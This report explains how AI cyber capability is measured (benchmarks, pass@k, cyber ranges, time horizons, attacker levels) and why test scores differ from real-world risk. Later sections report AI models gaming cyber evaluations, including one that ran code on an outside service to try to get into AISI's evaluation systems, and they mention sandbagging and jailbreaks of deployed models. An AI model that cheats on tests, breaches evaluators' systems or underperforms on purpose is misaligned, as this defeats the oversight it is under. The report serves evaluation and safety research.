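# Defining and measuring AI cyber capability, and how it differs from real-world cyber risk

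## What cyber capability, uplift and risk mean

AI cyber capability is what an artificial intelligence system can do to attack or defend computer systems under stated conditions. Developers and government institutes measure it mostly on large language models, which are programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and can write code and operate software. They give a model hacking tasks, count the ones it completes, and use the score to help judge how dangerous the model would be if malicious people used it. Real-world cyber risk, by contrast, is how likely harmful attacks are outside the test and how much harm they do.

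Capability and risk are related, but nobody can infer one directly from the other. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe the usual practice at leading AI companies as if-then rules: if a test shows that a model has reached a certain level of capability, the company adds certain safeguards. They object that companies following this procedure don't measure risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it.

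### How an attack unfolds

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has set it up, that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow. An exploit is the code or procedure that takes advantage of the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it, so no fix exists when the first attack comes. AI systems have been finding zero-days since at least 2024, when an AI agent (a model that works through many steps with software tools) in Google's Big Sleep project found an unknown, exploitable flaw in widely used software (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025, *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*). Many attacks don't need a zero-day, because attackers can use a stolen password or an old flaw that the owner never fixed.

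To describe the parts of an attack other than getting in, security specialists mostly use the vocabulary of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour kept by MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes its two main levels as tactics, which are an attacker's short-term goals, and techniques, which are the means of reaching them. The catalogue is based on observed attacks, and its first public version, in 2015, had 9 tactics and 96 techniques. The current version has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for ordinary organisations' networks (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026). Its newly documented campaigns include an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Most research on AI and hacking still refers to 14 tactics. The difference is small, because the extra tactic comes from splitting Defense Evasion into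 Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026).

An invented intrusion illustrates the tactics, with MITRE's names in brackets. A criminal group wants a ransom from a mid-sized furniture maker. It studies the firm's website and staff to learn whom to approach (Reconnaissance), then rents servers and buys tools (Resource Development). A bookkeeper opens a fake invoice, which lets the group into the network (Initial Access), and the group's program runs on the bookkeeper's computer (Execution). The program starts again whenever the computer restarts (Persistence) and receives commands from the group's server (Command and Control). The bookkeeper's account has limited access, so the group obtains administrator rights (Privilege Escalation). It makes its activity look like normal office work (Stealth) and disables the software that would raise an alarm (Defense Impairment).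 It steals more passwords (Credential Access), maps the network (Discovery) and moves from machine to machine until it reaches the server that holds the designs and customer records (Lateral Movement). There it gathers the files (Collection), copies them out (Exfiltration) and encrypts the originals, which stops the factory (Impact).

In real intrusions, attackers may take the tactics in a different order, repeat some several times and skip others, as Murray and colleagues point out. But the later steps still depend on the earlier ones, as they do in the invented case. If the group never gets beyond the bookkeeper's account, its skill at scrambling files won't help it.

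### Capability, propensity, uplift and risk

Public discussion of dangerous AI tends to mix up four things. The first two, capability and propensity, are properties of the AI system. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it successfully. Testers see only performance. If a model breaks into a test system, it can do so under those conditions, unless it got lucky or had memorised the answer from its training data. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools or too few attempts.

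Propensity covers both a model's refusal to write a working exploit that it could write and a model's attack on a system nobody asked it to touch. It has to be measured differently from capability. In the standard statistical model of a capability, the chance of success rises with the test-taker's ability and falls with the task's difficulty, so more ability never hurts. Because a propensity can be too strong or too weak, Romero and colleagues place each of 28 propensities on a scale from −3 to +3 and give every test item a band on that scale. If nothing else interferes, a system does well on an item when its own tendency lies inside the band. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) notes that evaluation has concentrated on capabilities and that most existing indicators of propensity only count instances of a bias or tendency. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports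 that under the European Union's code of practice, AI providers are expected to examine propensities as a source of risk alongside capabilities.

For deliberate misuse, a model's tendency to refuse matters only if attackers cannot get around it. Murray and colleagues assume that they can, either by defeating a commercial model's safeguards or by modifying a model whose parameters anyone can download. Their estimate of the model's contribution therefore depends only on its capability. The assumption is cautious, but it will overstate the danger wherever safeguards hold.

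Uplift is what attackers achieve with an AI system beyond what they would achieve without it. It depends on the attackers as much as on the model, and measuring it requires a baseline, meaning the attacks and harm expected without the system. If a model can write a flawless fake invoice, a gang with a fluent writer gains almost nothing, while a gang working in a foreign language may gain a lot, even though the model's capability is the same. Murray and colleagues divide uplift by its effect: attacks succeed more often (efficacy uplift), attackers launch more of them (volume uplift), or attackers can take on larger and better-defended victims (target uplift).

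Phishing, or fraud by deceptive email, is a case where AI had the capability but uplift was hard to find. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write phishing emails fluently. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda report that the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing between 2022 and 2023. An industry group that counts attacks recorded a sudden drop in 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away internet domain names. Writing the email may never have been the bottleneck, the step that most limits how often attackers succeed. Criminals may instead have been slow to adopt the tool, as the two researchers also acknowledge, and one early year of complaints is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

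In the same paper, Lukošiūtė and Swanda separate all four ideas most clearly. They gave leading models of the time 100 realistic requests for help that an attacker might type into a chat window. The models usually complied (propensity) and were moderately accurate (capability). The researchers judged that such help gave attackers a limited advantage (uplift) and rated the overall danger as moderate (risk). Readers given only the compliance rate, or only the accuracy, would have had to guess the other three results. The models and figures are now out of date.

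### Risk as a quantity

The standard definition of risk in engineering comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer goes into a list as a triplet of scenario s, probability p and damage x, and the risk is the whole list:

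R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

No list of this kind is complete, so they add a final category, with its own probability, for everything the analyst has not thought of.

They also separate risk from hazard, the source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it carries a large risk in a rowboat but a small one in a liner. Formally, a hazard is the same list without the probabilities. A capability score describes a hazard rather than a risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) criticize current practice on this point in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, arguing that scores are inputs to a risk model and should not be mistaken for its output.

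For cyber attacks, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build risk from four factors, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the same four as the places where AI can add to it. Multiplied together, they yield a working formula:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × harm per success

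This table uses invented figures to show how the formula's result changes when an AI system raises only attackers' success rate.

| Factor | Without the AI system | With it | Evidence that bears on the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 groups | 200 groups | Police and intelligence work on who attacks |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 50 | 50 | Incident counts, attackers' costs |
| Probability of success | 2% | 3% | Capability tests, for the steps they resemble |
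| Harm per success | $500,000 | $500,000 | Insurance claims, victims' losses |
| Expected yearly harm | $100 million | $150 million | |

The added $50 million a year is the marginal risk. The total would also have been $150 million if the system had left the success rate unchanged but let each group make 75 attempts instead of 50. A test of whether the model can solve hard hacking tasks might not have detected that increase in risk. Small changes also compound, so raising each factor by one fifth more than doubles the product.

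So a capability test directly informs only part of one of the four factors, the probability of success. Murray and colleagues treat an attack as a chain in which every necessary step must succeed, so the overall probability is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones worked. If those chances are 90%, 90%, 90% and 5%, the attack succeeds about 3.6% of the time. An AI system that makes the three easy steps certain raises this to 5%, while one that only doubles the chance of the hard step, to 10%, raises it to 7.3%. A model can therefore score very well on tasks that resemble the easy steps and add little to the danger. Inferring the product of all four factors from its score also requires eight linking assumptions, which this report covers later.

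Long before anyone applied this formula to AI, Kaplan and Garrick called it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, because multiplication erases the difference between rare disasters and frequent minor losses. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion has the same expected value as the certainty of losing $1 million, but a finance director would not treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick prefer a curve that shows the probability of reaching each level of damage. Because the analyst is unsure where that curve lies, they use a family of curves.

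Multiplying averages can also mislead when the factors are related, as they often are in crime. For example, the most skilled groups may choose the richest victims. It helps to work through separate scenarios, as Murray and colleagues do with nine, from amateur phishing to state espionage, each with its own estimates. The expected yearly loss in dollars is still useful for comparing scenarios, but because it is an average, it doesn't show how bad the worst outcomes could be.

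### Operational definitions

Putting a number on cyber capability requires an operational definition, which defines a concept by the procedure for measuring it. For example, a model's cyber capability could be defined as the share it solves of the 40 puzzles in a test called Cybench, where solving a puzzle means retrieving a hidden string of text.

The idea goes back to the American physicist Percy Bridgman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman produced pressures so extreme that every existing gauge failed, so he had to devise new ways to measure them. In 1927 he proposed that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it. His main example was length. People measure a table with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing light, so for Bridgman these were strictly two concepts. He accepted one name for both only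 because the two methods give the same results wherever both are possible.

Scientists adopted the practice because it makes a vague word testable. The psychologist Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, defined hunger as the time since the last feeding, so any other laboratory could reproduce the condition exactly. Similarly, two teams that disagree about what "dangerous" means can still run the same hacking puzzles and compare results.

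The weakness of Bridgman's strong version is that nobody can ask whether a procedure is a good one, because the procedure is the whole meaning of the concept and so is correct by definition. A sick rat that has not eaten for a day counts as hungry, whatever it feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that later psychologists kept operational definitions as provisional tools and checked each against everything else they knew about the concept. Hacking scores need to be checked in the same way. The claim that a model is highly capable at hacking is wider than the claim that it solved 80% of the puzzles, so it needs evidence from other procedures, such as trials on simulated networks, that agrees with the puzzle results where the two overlap. The two claims are easy to confuse because both are described as cyber capability.

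The word "operational" has a second, unrelated sense in this field, referring to actual attack operations. Security researchers use "operational constraints" to mean the practical difficulties attackers face, and the operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, grade attack operations from amateur attempts to the top priorities of the most capable states.

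## How a cyber capability is turned into a measurable task

The claim "this model can move through a company network" can't be tested as it stands, because it leaves out how big the network is, whether anyone is guarding it, and how many tries the model gets. To make the claim testable, an evaluator has to specify nine things: the goal, the model's starting access, the information it receives, its tools, its budget, the defences in place, the human help it may use, the rule for scoring an attempt, and the pass mark.

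### Specifying one claim in full

A model's scaffold is the software around it that provides tools, memory and repeated attempts. The model's budget is usually a number of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a test close to the claim about company networks. It uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where testers can safely try multi-step attacks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes one that imitates a small corporate network and takes 32 steps to cross. With that network and some invented details, the full claim could be that the model copies a file from the last server of an undefended 32-step network in at least five of ten attempts. It would also specify that the model starts from an ordinary employee's account, knows only which file to fetch, and works alone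 with standard tools and at most 100 million tokens per attempt.

The table changes one item at a time and leaves the other eight alone.

| Item | Original setting | Changed setting | What a pass would now show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Copy a file from the last server | Take over any second machine | The model can take one step onward |
| Starting access | An employee's account | The company's public website | The model can also break in |
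| Information | The name of the file | A map of the network and its flaws | The model can carry out a plan that others have mostly worked out |
| Tools and scaffold | Standard tools, simple scaffold | A scaffold built for such networks | The model and that scaffold can do it together |
| Budget | 100 million tokens | 2 million tokens | The model can do it cheaply |
| Defences | None | Alarms and a security team | The model can do it against opposition |
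| Human help | None | An expert steps in when the model is stuck | An expert and the model can do it together |
| Scoring rule | The file, or nothing | One point per step | The model usually gets a certain distance |
| Pass mark | 5 of 10 attempts | 1 of 10 attempts | The model can do it occasionally |

Some of these seemingly minor changes have large effects. AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on its ranges by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill to do this. A test that stops at 10 million tokens will therefore underestimate any attacker who can pay for more.

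Information can leak into a test by accident. The American standards agency NIST reviewed logs of models with internet access attempting Cybench's capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the goal is to find a hidden string called the flag. Three times, OpenAI's GPT-5 found a solution that someone had posted online, and OpenAI's o3 did so once. Those passes measured the ability to look up an answer. Four cases probably changed the overall scores very little, but the flaw would matter more for a model that searched more often. NIST advises evaluators to read the logs, close such loopholes and standardise what a model may use. There is no settled format for reporting these conditions. When NIST asked for comments on a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in early 2026, it wrote that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge.

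Much of the difference between the vague claim and what AISI tests lies in defences and starting access. AISI's test networks have no defenders, and the model starts with a foothold inside. AISI warns that success on these networks doesn't show how the model's abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

Real attackers divide the work between people and models in whatever way is effective. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes an intrusion campaign, labelled GTG-1002, in which a model supported reconnaissance, exploit development and handling of stolen data, while skilled people chose the targets, checked results and made the key decisions. A test of the model alone would have underestimated what that team could do, but a test with an expert's help would provide little evidence about what novices could do.

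The scoring rule needs a reliable judge. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) made 225 attempts on each of two chatbots to extract harmful answers, such as a phishing template, and used another language model to judge which ones worked. The judge counted 40% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 as successes, but one of the researchers read those answers and found nothing a criminal could act on. For GPT-4o, the same check reduced the rate from 61% to 46%. A single reader is a weak basis for exact rates, and automated graders using a published rubric put Claude's rate between 2% and 12%, but they also rated GPT-4o far more harmful than Claude. Hacking tasks mostly avoid this problem because the scorer only has to check whether the model retrieved the flag.

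### Success rates and repeated attempts

The simplest statistic is the success rate on a single attempt, which researchers write as pass@1. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%. Its success rate is therefore 30% when measured per attempt, but about 97% when measured as solving the task at least once in ten attempts.

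The right k for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, depends on whether the attacker can retry unnoticed. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl et al., 2025) calls an environment stateful if it keeps the effects of earlier attempts. A login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords is stateful, so the paper sets k to 1. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like, so a large k is more appropriate.

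Many attacks fall in between, because a failed attempt sometimes raises an alarm and sometimes doesn't. Suppose each failure carries a chance d of detection, and detection ends the attack. The chance of success within k attempts is then

p × (1 − r^k) / (1 − r), where r = (1 − p)(1 − d)

With ten attempts, the same 30% model has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once if defenders notice none of its failures. If being noticed ends the attack, the chance drops to 68% when defenders notice one failure in five, 46% when they notice half, and 30% when they notice every failure. The model is equally capable in all four cases. An attacker who doesn't care which company they breach can partly escape this limit by starting again at another company.

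In practice evaluators don't know p and have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. The usual formula, which Wei and colleagues also use, is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of runs, c the number that succeeded, and C(a, b) the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 4 of 12 runs succeed, there are 220 ways to pick three runs and 56 ways to pick three failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/220, or about 75%. Evaluators compute this for each task and then average. The order matters, because an average success rate of 30% has more than one possible cause. A model that has a 30% chance on every task will solve nearly all of them in ten attempts. A model that always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven will still be at 30% after ten attempts, or a thousand.

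Published values of k, the number of attempts a model gets at each task, vary widely. Wei and colleagues list 3 for Cybench's own tests, 5 for a benchmark from New York University, 12 for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model with a 30% chance of solving each task on any one attempt would score 66% with three attempts and 99% with twelve, so a reader who compared two developers' percentages without checking k could easily conclude that equally capable models were far apart.

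The number of runs also affects how precisely a success rate can be measured. AISI reports its cyber range results out of ten attempts, and six successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 83% for the true success rate.

### Steps completed and cost per success

On long tasks, evaluators often count steps as well as completions, and the two measures can give very different results. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on a 32-step network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models (those whose parameters the public cannot download). Kimi K3 was therefore about 60% as good as the leaders when measured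 by steps, but about one sixth as good when measured by completions.

When the damage comes only at the end of an attack, the completion rate tracks harm more closely than the average number of steps completed, but it stays at zero until some model finishes. Between August 2024 and February 2026, AISI ran seven successive models on its corporate network task. The best run stopped at step 22, so the completion rate was zero throughout, even though the average number of steps completed at 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 to 9.8. However, an average hides the spread between runs. A model that always stops at step 17 has the same average as one that finishes all 32 steps half the time and otherwise stops at step 2, but only the second is useful to a thief whose target is the last server.

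Cost per success is the average cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it works. It is probably the statistic closest to how a criminal would reason, since a 1% success rate may be profitable if attempts cost a few cents. For example, *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) describes a hacking agent with an added module that uses game theory to work out promising moves and gives the agent a written summary. On one simulated exercise, the module raised the success rate from 13.3% to 42.9% and cut the cost per success from $2.71 to $0.12. The higher success rate accounts for only a threefold saving, so the rest of the 23-fold reduction must come from cheaper attempts, which the success rate does not measure.

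The same study computes the expected time to a success by dividing average duration by success rate. This time fell from 126 minutes to 47, even though successful attempts took slightly longer (20.2 minutes, up from 16.7). I think these figures understate an attacker's waiting time, since failures may run to the exercise's 40-minute limit.

### Time horizon

A time horizon expresses a model's capability as human working time. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes at a stated success rate. To compute one, researchers estimate the human time for each task, run the model on all of them, and fit a curve to its success rate as tasks get longer. A common form of the curve is

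chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls off. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of three hours has an 80% horizon of 45 minutes. Both figures describe the same results.

A time horizon therefore means little without its success rate and token budget. AISI, for example, estimates that with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's test suite. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, uses a 50% success rate and two million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, so its time horizons are not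 directly comparable with AISI's. The number of attempts also matters. The first estimates in *extending cyber task horizons* (2025) came from a single attempt per task, which its author lists as a limitation.

AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates of how long the rest would take. The method also fails when a model is too capable for the tasks. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and the strongest models it tested solved nearly all the longest ones, so their success rates did not fall as tasks got longer and AISI could not estimate a horizon. AISI keeps its token limit low partly to avoid this.

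A model with a three-hour horizon may finish in minutes rather than work for three hours. Researchers who study attackers use the term differently. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses it for how long an attacker pursues a goal, from under 24 hours to six months or more.

### Dividing up the field

A specification covers one task. To assess cyber capability in general, evaluators also have to choose which tasks to set, and that choice depends on how they divide the field.

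One way to divide cyber capability into tasks is by attack stage, usually using ATT&CK's tactics or a similar list. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) splits representative attacks into phases and looks for the bottlenecks, partly by asking experts what resources each phase required in historical cases. This directs testing to the phases where automation would help attackers most. However, a task's stage is a poor guide to its difficulty. For example, Discovery includes mapping both a dentist's office network and a bank's, which is usually much harder.

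*Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, by Irregular, a company that tests advanced models for security risks, separates capabilities from domains. A capability is the ability to apply cyber knowledge to reach a goal, and a domain is the setting in which someone applies it, such as mobile phones or industrial control systems. The paper lists five main capabilities: gathering intelligence, developing malicious tools, using tools, staying hidden, and gaining access by exploiting software flaws or deceiving people. A model that finds flaws in web applications may fail on office workstations, so a result in one domain is weak evidence about another.

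Irregular adds a list of "cyber-strengths", advantages big enough to let an attacker strike on a much larger scale or reach well-protected targets. Its examples include breaking common encryption, planting a weakness in a widely used technical standard, and having Microsoft's internal documentation for Windows. Having that documentation depends on access, so no test of a model's skill will detect it.

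The taxonomy leaves out general coding and planning because neither is specific to security. A model could therefore do well on every item in the taxonomy and still fail to combine those skills into an attack. Irregular acknowledges that weak planning often limits models, and monitors it separately.

The operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, classify attack operations by their resources. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, devised them in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) to describe who might steal an AI model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions.

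| Level | People | Time | Budget up to | Infrastructure at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major |
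| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100, from various professions | A year | $10 million | Vast, with state resources |
| OC5, top-priority operations by top institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State-level, built over decades |

OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who have far less money and skill but already have inside access. Each level describes an operation, so one attacker can run operations at several levels. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. RAND's experts also scored how feasible various attack methods are for a single operation at each level. If many groups try, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher, for the same reason that pass@10 exceeds pass@1.

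Each level of the scale includes everything the lower levels can do. RAND presents this as a deliberate simplification, and it makes the levels easy to use. Murray and colleagues use them to describe the attackers in their risk scenarios, and use ATT&CK to describe the attackers' steps. But AI may raise one resource without the others. An amateur with $1,000, no infrastructure and a model that can hack as well as ten professionals doesn't fit any level. For such cases it is better to rate skill, money, time and infrastructure separately, although four ratings are less convenient than a single level.

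### What a state needs besides skill

The upper levels of the scale involve hundreds of people, most of whom don't write exploits. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) breaks a state's offensive capability down into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, considers people the most important, and includes linguists, lawyers, strategists and specialists on the target country as well as technical staff. Some people have to be on site. Stuxnet, the malicious program that the United States and Israel used against Iran's nuclear centrifuges, relied on intelligence from a Dutch mole who posed as a mechanic.

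Model tests are most directly relevant to exploits. Smeets thinks people exaggerate the importance of zero-days, and quotes a former head of the US National Security Agency's hacking unit, who said that persistence and focus will get attackers into any large network without zero-days. If that's right, we may learn more about everyday danger from tests that use known flaws and stolen passwords than from discoveries of zero-days.

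Tests cover tools only in part. They can show that a model writes a working program, but an attacker also has to know how the program will behave on a network they haven't seen from the inside. States build their own cyber ranges to rehearse for this reason. Tests also cover some of the technical staff's work, such as finding flaws and operating tools. They barely cover infrastructure, because the evaluator supplies the machines and connections that real attackers have to obtain themselves. The Russian group Fancy Bear, for example, spent more than $95,000 on infrastructure for its operations around the 2016 American election.

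These tasks leave out organisation altogether. In Smeets's example, US Cyber Command could wipe an Iranian oil company's server without changing Iranian foreign policy. If changing that policy was the aim, an agent that deleted the right files would pass the test even though the operation had failed. But Smeets was writing about states, and before the current generation of AI agents. A ransomware gang doesn't need lawyers or pursue foreign policy goals, so the technical skill a model could provide is a larger share of what the gang lacks.

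### The model or the model with its scaffold

A better scaffold can raise the score of an unchanged model, so researchers disagree about what the score measures. Riegler and colleagues argue that offensive capability belongs to the model, the scaffold and the test procedure together. They planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and had a very small language model (1.2 billion parameters) look for them. The model found all nine when it ran inside a full set of security tools, but without the hand-built parts it could not trigger any and identified the right line of code for only two.

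Conventional pattern-matching and automated crash testing had found seven of the nine flaws, and the one finding credited to the model duplicated another component's work. It would therefore be wrong to report that the model found all nine. The researchers had also refined the tools against the same nine flaws over five versions, so they rely on the gap between the two set-ups and don't treat the perfect score as evidence about other software.

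That gap is convincing for a tiny model, but it is weak evidence about the strongest models, because the experiment never varied model size. For the strongest models, Riegler and colleagues cite a study of a system called AgentFlow, in which one model's pass rate on 89 command-line tasks, not specifically hacking tasks, ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the scaffold. The jump from 13.3% to 42.9% in *Cybersecurity AI* suggests that the scaffold also matters for hacking, though it comes from a single exercise.

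One argument for testing models alone is that it makes their scores easier to compare. AISI uses a simple scaffold (the software around the model) and a low token limit, and accepts that this understates what models can do, because otherwise it couldn't tell whether a higher score came from a better model or a better scaffold. Another argument is that, before release, a developer can test its model but not the scaffolds that strangers will build later. A developer or government can also restrict access to a model, whereas anyone with the expertise can write a scaffold and share it.

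Riegler and colleagues accept much of this, including that restricting models buys time and that uncertainty about future scaffolds is a reason for caution. They disagree with their critics about who can build a good scaffold. The critics argue that if it takes rare expertise, restricting the model stops the typical attacker. Riegler and colleagues reply that the policies are aimed at states and organised criminals, who have that expertise, and that a scaffold becomes widely available once someone publishes it. The newest models may weaken the expertise argument further. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that hard puzzles which defeated most people using chatbots in 2025 can now be solved by anyone who can install Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent. This also supports the critics, since a test with a generic scaffold would then be a fair approximation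 of what many attackers have.

The dispute had practical consequences in June 2026, when the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic turned both off for everyone to comply. Anthropic believed the cause was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that essentially amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It objected that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Riegler and colleagues point out that the government restricted the model itself based on evidence about the model combined with a particular prompt and task. Nobody had an agreed way to measure how much capability the jailbreak added. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, after testing the safeguards.

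Both kinds of test are worth running. A fixed, simple scaffold is right for testing whether this year's model is better than last year's. To estimate what attackers could do, evaluators should use the best scaffold that attackers could plausibly build. Wei and colleagues set a limit on the attacker's resources by giving an imaginary attacker eight hours on one high-end AI chip to improve an agent without outside help. This raised the agent's success rate on a set of puzzles from a high-school competition by more than 40% relative to the starting point. An attacker with more resources might do better still, so even this score is a lower bound. Riegler and colleagues want developers to label their scores as lower bounds and to publish the conditions of elicitation, which is the effort made in a test to bring out a model's best performance.

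## The assumptions between a test score and a risk estimate

Even a score from the best scaffold that attackers could plausibly build only describes what happened in a test. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of hacking puzzles, and an analyst concludes that ransomware gangs will extort more money next year. That conclusion depends on eight linking assumptions, the claims that must hold for a test score to support an estimate of risk:

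1. The task tests the skill it names.
2. The test brought out what the model can do.
3. Success carries over to real, defended targets.
4. Attackers can get the capability.
5. They would use it.
6. The tested step was a bottleneck.
7. Defenders do not adapt enough to cancel the gain.
8. The resulting attacks do the harm supposed.

A failed assumption can distort the estimate in either direction. The score understates the risk if testers gave the model too few tokens, and overstates it if criminals can't get the model or don't want it.

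Developers have mostly left assumptions like these unstated. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to write them down, using the example of a claim that a model is too weak to add unacceptable cyber risk. It splits that claim into smaller ones and lists the evidence for each, along with its "defeaters", the ways it could be false. The template treats every claim as either true or false, though the paper suggests that probabilities would be more accurate. Probabilities would also show how quickly doubt accumulates. An analyst who is 90% sure of each of the eight assumptions, and whose doubts about them are unrelated, should be only 43% sure that all eight hold.

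### Whether the score measures the model's ability

A model can pass a test without using the skill the test is meant to measure. In one of NIST's tests, a model had to exploit a known software flaw to make a server stop responding. The automatic scorer only checked whether the server had stopped. GPT-4o ignored the flaw and flooded the server with data until it went down. That would be enough for an attacker who only wanted to take the server down, but it is no evidence that the model can write an exploit.

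Models now look for such shortcuts often enough that evaluators have to check for them. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), every model tested for this behaviour sometimes tried to break the rules of a cyber task or go outside its scope. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. AISI reads the transcripts by hand and knows of no successful cheating in its published results. Evaluators who don't read the transcripts may report scores that are too high. Asking the models instead would not be enough, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

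A mislabelled task can also make a model look weaker than it is. Mythos Preview failed to finish an AISI exercise about attacking industrial equipment because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through first. The failure is therefore weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

Poor elicitation makes scores too low. One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours to cross, and no model managed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 20 million would have reported that no model could do it. A fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first, and these tend to be the ones that matter most for judging danger. The effect on an average score can still look small, because models needed more than 10 million tokens for only about 8% of the cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI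 Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do*.

Goemans and colleagues point out that how much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker. Modest effort may be enough to estimate what amateurs could do with a model. But a state might train the model further on a private collection of software flaws that no evaluator has, so even a thorough test could underestimate what the state could do with it. They also consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, though in 2024 they thought existing models were very unlikely to be capable of it.

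### Real, defended targets

Tests leave out much of what makes real attacks hard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an association of leading AI developers, notes that testers tell the model exactly what to look for, while a real attacker has much vaguer goals. It also notes that cyber ranges often have no defenders. A model could get through an undefended range by trying every possible route, but the same approach on a bank's network could set off an alarm within minutes.

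When Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's ranges, AISI therefore concluded only that the model can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks on its own. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested models on real web applications, on networks like those of a business, and against some defences. The models broke into applications and adjusted their attacks to get past defences, but the study concludes that they are not yet reliable autonomous attackers.

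AI developers express similar reservations about their own tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls strong performance on capture-the-flag puzzles "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of real-world uplift, because the puzzles don't require a model to keep its access to a network, find new flaws on a large scale or attack well-protected systems. The report is right that strong performance isn't sufficient, but "necessary" goes too far, since a model that fails every puzzle could still help a gang write convincing emails in a foreign language.

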